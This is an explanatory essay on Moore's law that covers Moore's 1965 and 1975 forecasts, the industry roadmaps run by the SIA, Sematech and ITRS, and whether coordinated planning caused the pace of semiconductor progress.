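# Do semiconductor scaling trends persist when people invest to sustain them?

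## What did Moore observe, and which quantities are said to keep growing?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a roughly regular interval, now usually given as two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who published the first version in 1965, when he directed research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and who co-founded Intel three years later. Transistor counts have grown exponentially for about sixty years, and for much of that time chip makers planned their research and spending to sustain that growth. Semiconductors are therefore the usual example of a technological trend that people keep going by paying for it. The name now covers several trends, and Moore's original one was about cost, so whether the example holds up depends on which trend one means.

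### Basic terms

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch with no moving parts. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors and the wires between them on one piece of silicon. Factories called fabs build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into separate chips. Some chips don't work because they contain a defect, and the share that do work is called the yield.

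In lithography, a machine projects light through a patterned mask to print the pattern onto the wafer. Later steps turn the printed pattern into transistors and wires, so the fineness of the printing limits how small they can be. A node is one generation of this technology, including the lithography equipment and the other tools and materials it needs. According to the economist Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, the width of the smallest feature has historically shrunk by about 30 percent from one node to the next. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each component takes about half the area, and transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, roughly doubles. Node names such as "3 nm" no longer refer to a physical dimension.

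### The 1965 argument

Integrated circuits were a military product in the early 1960s. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that they cost significantly more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and civilian customers doubted that they would ever be cheap. One argument for doubt started from the yields of single transistors, which were 10 to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, a chip with eight transistors would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 400,000. This calculation assumes that each transistor on a chip fails independently, and its prediction was already wrong by 1965, when ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable to those of single devices.

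Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, answered the doubters with a U-shaped curve of cost per component against the number of components on a chip. "Components" here includes resistors and diodes as well as transistors. A simple circuit costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so at first the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the share of working chips, or yield, drops so fast that the cost per working component rises again. If a packaged chip costs C, holds n components and works with probability Y, then each working component costs C/(n × Y). For example, if every chip costs $10, a working component costs $1.11 when chips have 10 components and a 90 percent yield, 33 cents when they have 50 components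 and a 60 percent yield, and $1 when they have 200 components and a 5 percent yield.

In 1965 the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled each year as manufacturing improved, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least ten more years. He forecast that the lowest-cost circuit would have about 1,000 components in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. The evidence was thin. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the article's origin, counts five data points. The first was a single transistor from 1959, and Moore recalled that the last was a Fairchild device with about sixty components that was still in the laboratory. Doubling every year from one component in 1959 gives 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975, which explains the oddly exact forecast.

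This first version of the forecast did not require smaller features. Moore estimated that, with the tolerances manufacturers already worked to, transistors could sit two thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million to the square inch, so 65,000 would fill about a quarter of a square inch. Flamm also notes that smaller features were not needed, but he compares the forecast chips to a snack pizza, which is too big, since by Moore's figures they would measure about half an inch on a side. The yield on complex circuits did have to improve. Packaging then cost so much more than the silicon that manufacturers had no reason to raise yields further, but Moore saw no physical barrier to higher yields and thought existing processes would be enough. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. He expected yields to go as high as was economically justified, so even in 1965 the forecast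 rested on a judgement about what would be worth paying for.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, asked where the growth had come from. Annual doubling since the transistor of 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. He divided it among three causes, and Flamm writes the division as an equation:

components per chip = k × (area of chip ÷ area per component)

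The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold. Finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, with line widths falling from some 25 micrometres in the first integrated circuits, in 1961, to 5 in the newest device. Multiplying these two factors gives 640, which leaves about 100 for k. Moore attributed this remainder to the "cleverness" of device and circuit designers, who had given less and less of the surface to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components, and had shrunk the components towards the smallest size the process allowed.

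The factor of 100 for cleverness is a residual, so any error in the total carries over to it. The total of 65,000 is what annual doubling gives for 1975, not a count of components on a chip. At a museum event transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore said that the ten doublings he had forecast in 1965 had turned out to be nine. With nine doublings, the residual would be about 50, though cleverness would still be the largest of the three factors.

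Moore expected the gains from clever design to run out soon. He saw no reason why chips should stop getting larger, since the defects that limited their size were not fundamental and manufacturers could keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. He also expected no basic trouble with finer lines until they reached about a micrometre. But his data point for 1975 was a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which stores bits as packets of charge and moves them from one electrode to the next. Its electrodes were as close together as the process allowed, with no contacts inside the array, so designers had almost no wasted space left to remove. He estimated that cleverness could contribute at most one more factor of four, and concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components might double every two years instead of every year.

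Moore's two-year doubling period rests on rough arithmetic. Of the sixteen doublings since 1959, larger chips account for 4.3, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6. Larger chips and finer lines alone would produce a doubling about every 21 months. Moore later explained that, for simplicity, he had rounded the share from cleverness up to half of the total. The pace he reported in 2005 for the years since the revision was also a doubling about every 21 months, though the agreement is probably part luck.

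Moore also got the timing wrong. He expected annual doubling to continue for about five more years because Intel was developing larger charge-coupled memories, but these failed as products because alpha particles from the packaging material erased stored bits. Growth slowed at once, so actual chips fell below his curve but improved at about the rate he had forecast for later. Another extrapolation from the same talk was much less accurate. Moore had said that wafers were growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing, and a colleague calculated that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The wafers Moore praised in 2006 measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

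### Where the "18 months" comes from

Neither paper contains the often-quoted figure of 18 months. David House, a former Intel manager, offered one explanation at the 2005 event he hosted, which Microprocessor Report also printed. He said that a doubling of transistors every two years did little to sell processors, so Intel's marketing promoted a doubling of processor performance about every 18 months. People then applied the 18 months to transistors. Moore agreed with this account and gave House the credit.

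Flamm traces the 18-month figure to memory chips. DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, went on sale in 1970 with 1,024 bits per chip. Every three years, a new generation typically held four times as much as the last, which is a doubling every 18 months. Because the industry measured its progress by DRAM, the figure became part of Moore's law. Eighteen months is also midway between Moore's doubling times of one year and two years, and Tom Halfhill, in Microprocessor Report (2004), thinks people just took the midpoint. All of these accounts may be true, but only the DRAM account is based on counting something on a chip.

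Over several decades, the projected number of components depends a good deal on the doubling interval. Halfhill started from 50 components in 1965 and projected forward to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium M, an ordinary laptop processor in 2004, had 170 million transistors. The 24-month projection is the closest, but it is still too low by a factor of more than four.

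### One name, several quantities

The word "law" does not appear in Moore's 1965 article. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, coined the phrase "Moore's law" years later. By 2004, according to Halfhill, writers had applied it to clock frequency, power consumption, disk capacity, network bandwidth and even the business fortunes of a software company. Computing power involves seven quantities that need separating, because any one of them can stall while another grows.

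| Quantity | What it measures | What improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | The count on one piece of silicon | Higher density, or a larger chip |
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimetre | Smaller features, tighter layout |
| Cost per transistor | Dollars per working transistor | Density or yield rising faster than the cost of processing a wafer |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Faster switching, as far as heat permits |
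| Energy per operation | Joules per calculation | Lower voltage, smaller transistors, specialised circuits |
| Price-performance | Calculations per second per dollar of hardware | Faster chips, or cheaper ones |
| Total computing power installed | Calculations per second of all chips in use | Better price-performance, or more spending |

For price-performance and total computing power, calculations are usually counted in FLOP, and speed in FLOP/s. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

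Moore's 1965 quantity is not quite any of these. He plotted the number of components at which each one cost least, and the popular version dropped the condition about cost. Flamm shows what else has to hold before a rising count makes transistors cheaper:

cost per component = (processing cost per area of silicon × area of chip) ÷ components per chip

Moore's law in its popular form describes only the number of components on a chip. Flamm assumes that this number quadruples every three years. A new node halves the area per component over the same period, so the chip only has to double in size. If processing a given area of silicon costs the same as before, the cost per component halves, which is a fall of 21 percent a year. If the processing cost per area doubles instead, the number of components still quadruples, but the cost per component stays the same.

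The cost per area stayed fairly steady for a long time. Moore liked to describe chip making as a real-estate business in which silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre (some 25 cents per square millimetre) for as long as he had been in it. At a fixed price per area, doubling the number of transistors in a given area halves the cost of each.

Prices moved less regularly than this reasoning would suggest. According to quality-adjusted estimates collected by Flamm, DRAM prices fell by about 40 percent a year from 1975 to 1985, by 20 percent a year from 1985 to 1994, and at an annual rate of 64 percent between late 1995 and late 1998. During the slower decline of 1985 to 1994, there were trade disputes and government intervention, and demand for personal computers surged near the end. Prices depend on market conditions as well as technology, and Flamm thought the rapid declines of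 the late 1990s were unlikely to last.

The split between clock speed and transistor count became public in 2004, when Intel was retreating from higher frequencies for its Pentium 4 processors and some commentators announced that Moore's law was dying. Halfhill objected that the law describes how many components fit on a chip, and he expected that count to keep rising through chips with several processors side by side. Heat was what limited clock speed. A chip's power consumption is the energy of each operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, so the chip runs hotter unless the energy per operation falls as fast as the speed rises. According to Microprocessor Report's transcript, Moore told the audience that an Intel engineer had plotted the power density of the company's processors, and that the line passed the power density of a nuclear reactor on its way to that of the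 sun's surface. For decades smaller transistors had kept power per area in check, a rule engineers call Dennard scaling, but it was failing.

Unlike the other six quantities, total computing power can grow without technical progress, because buyers can order more chips. The closest long series in Moore's retrospective is the number of transistors shipped, which is only a loose measure of computing power because it includes memory. Annual shipments passed a billion billion in the early 2000s. During part of the 1970s, the industry made more transistors each year than had existed at the start of that year. Falling prices account for much of this growth, but spending rose too. The industry's revenue grew about a hundredfold between 1968 and the mid-2000s.

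This last quantity was the hardest to forecast. Moore recalled a 1964 panel of semiconductor executives in New York at which Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about a decade the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small groups of transistors that carry out one logical step) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Nobody seems to have combined these figures, which implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year and spend $30,000 making them. Moore had thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. The industry did reach Knowles's figure, and Hogan's was close once Moore allowed for inflation and larger wafers. Haggerty's forecast, which depended on how many gates people would use, was far too low.

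## How did an observation become a target for a whole industry?

Moore's forecast became a target in stages. It first guided the companies he worked for, then American chip makers and their suppliers, and from 1998 an international industry with a published schedule of what it had to achieve and when.

### Moore's curve at work

Moore was directing engineers and had chips to sell when he made his forecasts. Drawing on Moore's papers and interviews with Intel veterans, Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law to drive new processes and products at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and outcompete other firms. A manager can treat next year's point on the curve as the size of chip that engineers have to deliver, and a salesman can use it to persuade a customer to design a product around chips that don't exist yet.

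Thirty years after his 1975 forecast, Moore said he doubted that anyone had planned a business around it or even paid it much attention. But Intel had a practical reason to promote Moore's law. It bought materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies, and could keep up with the law only if those suppliers improved at the same pace. According to Lécuyer, Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted it heavily among people who worked in microelectronics.

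Robert Noyce, who had co-founded both Fairchild and Intel with Moore, brought the curve to a wider public in 1977 with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* that reused Moore's 1975 graph without adding any newer chips. Moore had plotted only chips close to the greatest complexity manufacturers could then achieve. His graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, as he explained in 1979, it was hard to find a product from those years that came near the limit. Manufacturing had improved faster than designers could find uses for it. Noyce's caption dropped the restriction to complex circuits, so his readers saw an unbroken rise in the complexity of chips in general over almost twenty years. The graphs were widely copied by other writers, and the phrase "Moore's law" reached general readers through Noyce.

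A company planning by the curve also had to know which product came next. DRAM made this easy because its generations came at regular intervals. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a dissertation on the industry's institutions, gives two reasons why DRAM set the pace. A memory chip is a huge array of identical cells, which made it a good test bed for new manufacturing processes. The first firms to sell a new generation could also charge high prices until the others caught up. Every maker knew roughly what the next chip would be and how much money it would lose by being late.

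### Japan's VLSI programme

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry built a research programme on this predictability. For four financial years from 1976, it brought five electronics companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba) together in joint laboratories to develop the manufacturing technology for very large-scale integration (VLSI), the industry's term for chips with more than about 100,000 components. Khan puts the total funding at $288 million, of which the state paid about 40 percent.

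The five companies never fully trusted one another, and Khan doesn't consider the programme a success at getting rivals to cooperate. It mainly benefited Japanese companies that made equipment for fabs. Japanese chip makers had relied heavily on American machines, and by one estimate the programme spent a quarter to a third of its money on them. Between 1977 and 1980, the imported share of equipment fell from 75 to 50 percent, and Japanese suppliers became much stronger in lithography.

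By the mid-1980s Japanese firms held over 80 percent of the DRAM market, and all but one American maker had left it. Khan attributes this partly to the better equipment, but also to conservative chip designs and to the size of the Japanese companies, which sold many other products and could afford larger fabs. However much the programme contributed, American executives saw it as both a model and a threat.

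### The SRC and Sematech

Five American chip makers (AMD, Fairchild, Intel, Motorola and National Semiconductor) founded the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA, in 1977 to represent them on trade and government policy. Its early campaigns against Japanese pricing failed, partly because computer makers liked cheap memory. The SIA then admitted companies that made chips for their own equipment, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. This gave it more political influence, but it had to find policies that both sellers and buyers of chips could accept. When Japanese firms beat the Americans to the 64-kilobit DRAM, both groups came to support joint research.

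In January 1982 the SIA set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), through which member companies pay for research at universities. Nearly all the members thought manufacturing was the most urgent subject, but few academics studied it. Robert Burger, the SRC's chief scientist, recalled that the SRC called one programme "Manufacturing Sciences" to make it more appealing to academics. In 1984 the SRC issued what Khan counts as one of the first collaborative roadmaps in the United States. Its goals for 1994 were lines 0.25 micrometres wide and DRAMs of 256 megabits. These goals were too ambitious, and a schedule the industry drew up in 1992 put both in 1998.

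Rivals who pooled their research also took a legal risk, since American antitrust law restricts cooperation among competitors. Congress reduced the risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's effects on competition rather than treat it as automatically illegal. Partners who register their venture with the government and later lose an antitrust case owe only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages.

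The SRC's members wanted help with production as well as research, but the SIA's board rejected two larger manufacturing projects, in 1983 and 1984. Opinion shifted as American firms kept losing ground. In 1986 Sandy Kane, a vice-president at IBM, toured the United States with what Khan calls an "obituary" for American chip making, while Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, met executives, academics and politicians to plan a joint venture. Advisers to the Defense Department reported that the armed forces also depended on the industry. In 1987 fourteen manufacturers founded Sematech, a research consortium that soon settled in Austin, Texas. Congress authorised $100 million a year for five years through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and the companies contributed about the same amount.

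The members disagreed about what Sematech was for. Smaller firms wanted it to develop manufacturing processes, larger ones wanted it to improve American equipment suppliers, and those with big military contracts shared DARPA's interest in flexible production of custom chips. Sematech eventually concentrated on the suppliers. This suited firms that didn't want to share their processes with competitors, and it addressed a shared suspicion that Japanese equipment companies were holding back new machines from American chip makers for a whole generation.

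To help suppliers, Sematech had to tell them what to build. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Sematech staff members Spencer and Seidel, traces the consortium's first roadmaps to workshops held between June 1987 and March 1988. About twenty planners from the future member companies first met in Monterey, California, where they compared American firms with their competitors and chose topics for some thirty detailed workshops, including lithography, etching, packaging and testing.

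The lithography group saw that it had to choose a technology quickly, because new machines took a long time to develop and had to print 0.35-micrometre lines by 1993. It listed candidates, including X-rays, and worked out what masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring equipment each would need. It didn't foresee that the ultraviolet light already in use would be good enough, which the industry decided only in 1994. Sematech met its deadline, demonstrating 0.35-micrometre technology on 200-millimetre wafers by the end of 1993.

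### How the national roadmap worked

A semiconductor roadmap is a published schedule, by year, of technical targets for chip makers and their suppliers. The US national roadmap grew out of a more aggressive plan. In April 1991 a presidential advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly a hundred people from companies, universities and government to North Carolina for a workshop called MicroTech 2000. Their task was to work out how the United States could have a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts, and use it to make a one-gigabit chip of SRAM, a faster kind of memory than DRAM. Spencer and Seidel recall a general feeling in the industry that the acceleration was possible, but also doubts about whether it was worth the money. According to Khan, many people thought the goals were too expensive and out of reach. Some leaders called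 for a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, but none followed.

The SIA took over the work and gave it to a new technology committee under Moore, then chairman of Intel. His committee dropped the attempt to beat the trend and planned for the industry to stay on it. The first edition, in 1992, started from current technology and set out the needs of five further generations, three years apart, up to 2007. The SIA published it the following year and distributed it free worldwide.

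Eleven working groups wrote the 1992 edition, each responsible for one part of chip making, such as lithography, packaging or the wiring between transistors. Each group circulated a draft among its members and revised it. In November, about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, to reconcile the drafts. The groups alternated between separate and joint sessions because one group's targets depended on another's. The wiring group, for example, had to know how fine a line the lithography group expected to print. At the end, participants debated the remaining disputes in an open session.

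Every group began from the same table of overall targets. Some of its rows, as Spencer and Seidel reproduce them, are these:

| Target | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DRAM capacity | 16 Mb | 64 Mb | 256 Mb | 1 Gb | 4 Gb | 16 Gb |
| DRAM chip area (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
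| Cost of processing a wafer ($ per cm²) | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.50 |

The first two rows are Moore's law in its popular form, with four times as many bits every three years. The last row restores the condition about cost, which the popular form omits. In 1992 a DRAM chip of 1.32 square centimetres at $4.00 per square centimetre cost $5.28 to process, or 33 cents per megabit. The planned chip of 2007, at 10 square centimetres and $3.50 per square centimetre, would cost $35, or about a fifth of a cent per megabit. With this table, the industry therefore committed to cutting the cost of a bit about 150-fold in fifteen years, or by 29 percent a year, leaving aside yield and packaging. Spencer and Seidel report that the industry had cut it by about 30 percent a year up to then.

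The cost was also divided among the steps of production, with 35 percent of the total ($1.40 of the $4.00 in 1992) allotted to lithography and 25 percent to etching and the layers of metal wiring. A company that made lithography machines could see how fine its machine had to print, by what year, and roughly how much the step could cost.

The common date mattered because a node needs all its tools at once. A company that spends years developing an etching machine for 0.25-micrometre lines earns little from it if the lithography machine that prints those lines arrives three years late, and a chip maker with nine of the ten machines it needs can't start production. Separate suppliers can't easily see each other's plans, and each has reason to wait until the others look ready. By the 1980s and 1990s, chip makers relied on a larger group of equipment companies, so they couldn't solve the problem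 by developing everything themselves. Khan describes the industry's joint research bodies as the way all these companies learned what the next technology would require.

Wafer size is a simple example. Almost every machine in a fab handles wafers, so changing their diameter means redesigning nearly all the machines. For the years from 2001, the 1992 table gave only a range of 200 to 400 millimetres, which was too wide for an engineer to design a machine around. The 1994 edition specified 300 millimetres for the 0.18 and 0.13 micrometre generations. In 1997 American and Japanese firms agreed on the standards for the change through a joint initiative.

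### The trend as a premise

For the 1994 edition, the organisers merged the eleven working groups into eight, and nearly 300 people debated the results at a one-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado. The coordinating committee assumed from the start that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts objected that this pace would be extremely hard to sustain, but they could not agree on how much progress would slow or when, so the committee kept the old rate.

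At this point the observation fully became a target. Moore had drawn his line through past chips and extended it. The committee took the extended line as given, and the working groups looked for ways to meet it. They did not need to believe that the trend was a law of nature. A schedule has to contain some number, and the historical rate was the only one that nobody had to defend. Using it also helped suppliers, because the dates would probably not move much from one edition to the next.

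The roadmap's table marked targets that no one knew how to meet. Khan mentions three such "roadblocks" with "no known solutions" in the 1998 edition, and an Intel researcher discussed them in *Science* the following year. Two concerned dopants, the impurity atoms that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Dopant atoms tended to cluster when packed too densely, and the few in a very small transistor would be unevenly distributed. The third was that the insulating layer under a transistor's control electrode was becoming so thin that electrons would tunnel through it. Later editions coloured targets without a known manufacturing solution red, and engineers used the name "red brick wall" for the years in which most of the table turned red.

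These marks showed researchers where the industry wanted help, and many of them took up those problems. The SRC rearranged its research programmes to match the chapters of the 1994 roadmap. Sematech adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, the US government used it to set funding priorities, and academics cited the problems it listed when they applied for grants. Spencer and Seidel estimate that the roadmap cost about $1 million a year to produce. Both men helped to organise the effort, so their praise for the culture of cooperation it created should be treated with some caution, though they also admit that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished.

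Khan finds that the roadmap also drew university research towards the industry's most pressing short-term problems just when the big corporate laboratories were cutting back on basic research. The roadmap scheduled yearly improvements to one technology but set no deadline for finding its replacement. The 1994 edition included a warning, in a section called "Needs Not Addressed", that too few people were studying the physical limits of shrinking transistors. The 1997 edition hardly mentions the subject. Companies and the government started a programme of university centres to look for more creative solutions, but for about a decade most of its money went to silicon transistors of the existing kind.

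### From a national to an international plan

Sematech's federal funding ended in 1996. By then American firms had regained the largest share of the world market, and the reasons for keeping the roadmap national had weakened. Suppliers sold to chip makers in several countries and had little use for a different schedule in each. In 1998 the industry associations of the United States, Japan, Korea and Europe jointly sponsored the roadmap, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. Paolo Gargini, who led the American delegation, recalled that the first round of international work changed more than half of the previous year's figures. By 1999 the SRC and Sematech, both founded to compete with Japan, had admitted foreign members.

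Lécuyer gives a less neutral account of the roadmaps. He argues that Moore and his associates established them to set the direction and pace of innovation, first nationally and then worldwide, and that their skilful management of the process helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Moore headed the SIA's technology committee, which fits this account. Intel's interests fit it too, because a firm that intends to be first at every node gains most when the whole supply industry is ready on its schedule. Other chip makers also gained because they could buy the same machines, and Khan argues that advances paid for by the leading firms spread quickly to the rest.

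Firms that shared a common plan still raced each other. Microprocessor makers competed to sell the fastest chip and moved ahead of the schedule. Khan compared several editions of the plan with actual processors and found that the gate length, a key dimension of the transistor, shrank faster than every edition had projected. A firm near the front had to meet each target by the published date at the latest to keep its position. The comparison doesn't show how much of this progress would have happened without the schedule.

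### The end of the common roadmap

A shared plan needs many firms that want the same thing, and in the 2000s their number fell. New fabs became so expensive that many companies stopped building them for the latest node. Khan cites a count by the market-research firm VLSI Research in which the number of firms with their own fabs at the frontier dropped from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. Equipment suppliers merged too. With so few companies left, a chip maker could deal with a supplier directly and had less reason to pay for research that would also help its remaining competitors. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung each bought shares in ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to concentrate their spending on its next generation of equipment. A consortium to prepare for 450-millimetre wafers stalled when Intel and Samsung left.

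The firms' needs also diverged. Personal computers had given the industry two standard products, memory and microprocessors, and improvements made for them helped every firm. By the 2010s, Apple, Google and Amazon were designing chips for their own purposes, and other companies were adding sensors or radio circuits to theirs. In response, the ITRS divided its subject into three areas: further shrinking of ordinary transistors, chips with added functions, and devices that might one day replace the silicon transistor. Only the shrinking of transistors had a yearly rate of progress that could be projected in a table, and only a few companies still worked on it.

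The SRC and Sematech last supported the 2013 edition, and by 2017 Sematech no longer existed as an independent organisation. The SIA withdrew its sponsorship after the 2015 edition, which came out in July 2016 and was the last ITRS. The IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronic engineers, took over in 2016 with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, chaired by Gargini. It covers whole computing systems as well as chips, but by the time it appeared, the leading manufacturers were already setting their dates outside the roadmap.

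Since then, the timing has depended mainly on the plans of individual companies. Foundries, which make chips that other firms design, announce their own nodes so that customers can start designing years ahead. TSMC, the largest, said in April 2025 that it would begin production on its A14 process in 2028. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which print chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, so its development schedule limits how soon any company can make the most advanced chips. Much of the early testing takes place at imec, a research centre in Belgium where chip makers and suppliers pay to work on processes several years before production. In 2024 imec and ASML opened a joint laboratory in the Netherlands, where companies could try ASML's newest type of EUV machine, along with masks and coatings for it, before receiving their own.

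Suppliers still have to be ready at the same time, but most of the coordination now happens under contract. Khan saw this change coming at imec and the SRC, where members increasingly paid for specific projects they chose themselves. He notes that such research is less of a public good than the older kind. Public roadmaps remain where many different companies still have to fit their work together. In 2023, with some funding from the US government's standards institute, the SRC published one for microelectronics and advanced packaging, which joins several chips and memory stacks so closely that they work as one device.

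## Did the planning cause the progress?

For decades, chips improved at roughly the pace the industry had planned for. Khan notes that scholars have therefore argued that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people believed the forecast and made it come true by acting on it. The match between plan and progress doesn't prove this, because the plan may have accurately forecast progress that would have happened anyway. Firms may have kept pace because they would otherwise have lost out to competitors, or the transistor may have been unusually easy to shrink. People may also have adjusted the law to fit what chip makers had achieved.

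### Expectations that confirm themselves

Flamm sees no physical reason why chips had to improve on Moore's timetable. He suggests that until the end of the 1980s, self-reinforcing expectations sustained the pace. Each firm expected its rivals to bring out the next generation on time, so it had to do the same to compete. If every firm had expected a slower pace, each might have earned more by slowing down. Flamm thinks this account fits DRAM especially well, since its makers came to accept three years as the normal interval between generations.

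Chip makers and their suppliers face a similar problem, which game theorists call a coordination game because each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. Suppose a chip maker and a tool maker each have to decide whether to be ready for the next node in two years or in three, and production can't start until both are ready. The profits in this table are invented, with the chip maker's first and the tool maker's second:

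| | Tool maker ready in two years | Tool maker ready in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker ready in two years | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Chip maker ready in three years | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A firm that finishes early alone has paid for rushed development and must wait a year for any income. Both firms would rather finish in two years, but a firm that expects the other to take three should take three as well. If the chip maker thinks the tool maker will be ready in two years with probability p, it earns 4p on average by hurrying and 2 by waiting, so it should hurry only if p is above one half.

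The problem gets harder with more suppliers. Suppose a chip maker needs ten new tools from ten companies and thinks each company is 90 percent likely to be ready in two years. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten tools are ready is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chip maker waits. If it thinks each supplier is 95 percent likely to be ready, the chance rises to about 60 percent and it hurries. A published date can raise confidence by that much, even if nobody enforces it, because every company sees the date and knows the others do too. Flamm thinks something like this may have happened in the 1990s, when a large group of chip makers announced specific new targets and so gave suppliers a reason to believe that the pace would pick up.

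The game shows only that a public date could matter. By the same reasoning, a date could also slow an industry down, and rivals who would all earn more at a slower pace might use a roadmap to agree to slow down. When Flamm wrote, recent roadmaps had proposed longer intervals between nodes and a quadrupling of DRAM capacity every four years instead of three. He allowed that there might be technical reasons for this, but warned that governments might have to reconsider the boundary between cooperation and collusion.

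### A target that moved

A forecast can cause an outcome only if people make it first and then stick to it. It is doubtful that they did this with Moore's law before about 1980. Its doubling time changed from one year to two, and then to the 18 months of the DRAM generations. Microprocessors later became as important as memory but held fewer transistors per square millimetre, so they would have fallen below the DRAM curve. Writers often plotted microprocessor speed in instructions per second instead, and called that Moore's law too. The density of DRAM chips sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s doubled about every 26 months, which matches none of the familiar intervals.

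Moore's law was revised to fit what had already happened, so its early accuracy is weak evidence that it was self-fulfilling. The later record is better evidence because, for that period at least, firms had a stable forecast to act on. By the early 1980s, DRAM makers expected to quadruple capacity about every three years, and from 1992 the industry roadmap put dates to this expectation.

### Competition punished delay

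DRAM makers also had more to lose from running late once Japanese companies entered the market. In the 1970s, only a few firms, nearly all American, could make a new memory chip in volume. If they were late, the whole generation of chips was late, and none of them lost much.

This had changed by the time the 64-kilobit DRAM reached the market around 1980. Most American makers tried to get ahead by building in advances that could also be used in the next generation, the 256-kilobit chip, and ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms enlarged and improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly and at great expense. The delay was costly because the unit cost of a memory chip falls steeply as output grows. The first sellers could cut their prices as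 their costs fell, and latecomers had to match those prices while their own costs were still high.

Under competition, firms therefore suffered for aiming too far ahead as well as for being late, which helps to explain why they kept to a common interval, but not why that interval was three years. A firm that fears its rivals will be on time still needs some idea of when that will be, and on this point the explanation from competition overlaps with Flamm's. The two differ over what would happen without the shared forecast. If expectations set the pace, firms might settle on a slower one, but if competition set it, they would keep racing as fast as their engineers could manage. Planning also contributed to the Japanese challenge, through the VLSI programme.

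### A design that could be shrunk again and again

Khan puts more weight on the transistor itself. From the late 1960s, chip makers moved to the MOSFET, a transistor in which the voltage on an insulated electrode switches the current on and off. Early MOSFETs were slower than the bipolar transistors they replaced, but they were simpler and cheaper to make and could be packed more densely. Chips based on MOSFETs and related devices grew from under 2 percent of American firms' sales of integrated circuits in 1968 to over 52 percent in 1978. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking the MOSFET by changing its dimensions, voltage and dopant concentration together. Engineers could then use these rules as a general guide to designing each smaller generation of transistors.

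A recipe like this makes planning much easier. The roadmap's groups could fill in a table fifteen years ahead because every column described a smaller version of the same device. Sustained investment could fail where no such device existed. In 1967, IBM began a project to build computers from Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that promised higher speed at much lower power. It gave up in 1983 after extensive research. Technical problems remained, and silicon chips had improved so much that most of the expected advantage had gone. This is only one company's project, but it suggests that sustained investment was not enough by itself.

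But people didn't know in advance how far the transistor would shrink. In 1962 two researchers at the electronics company RCA calculated that many components were already within a factor of two to five of the smallest possible size. Engineers learned that such limits were wrong by repeatedly paying to develop the next step, and they might have stopped earlier if they had expected less. Dennard's rules also describe what happens to a transistor when it shrinks to 70 percent of its former size, but not how long the industry will take to get there. So if planning had an effect of its own, it should show up in how fast transistors shrank.

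### From three-year to two-year nodes

The nearest thing to a test came in the 1990s, when the pace changed. Until then, a new node typically arrived every three years. In 1992 Sematech adopted a long-range plan to shorten the interval. According to Flamm, the 1994 roadmap still had nodes three years apart, but manufacturers introduced the 250-nanometre node a year early. The 1997 edition then allowed two years for the step to 180 nanometres, which the industry reached in 1999. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but manufacturers ignored it and introduced the 130-nanometre node in 2001, again after two years and three years ahead of the 1992 schedule.

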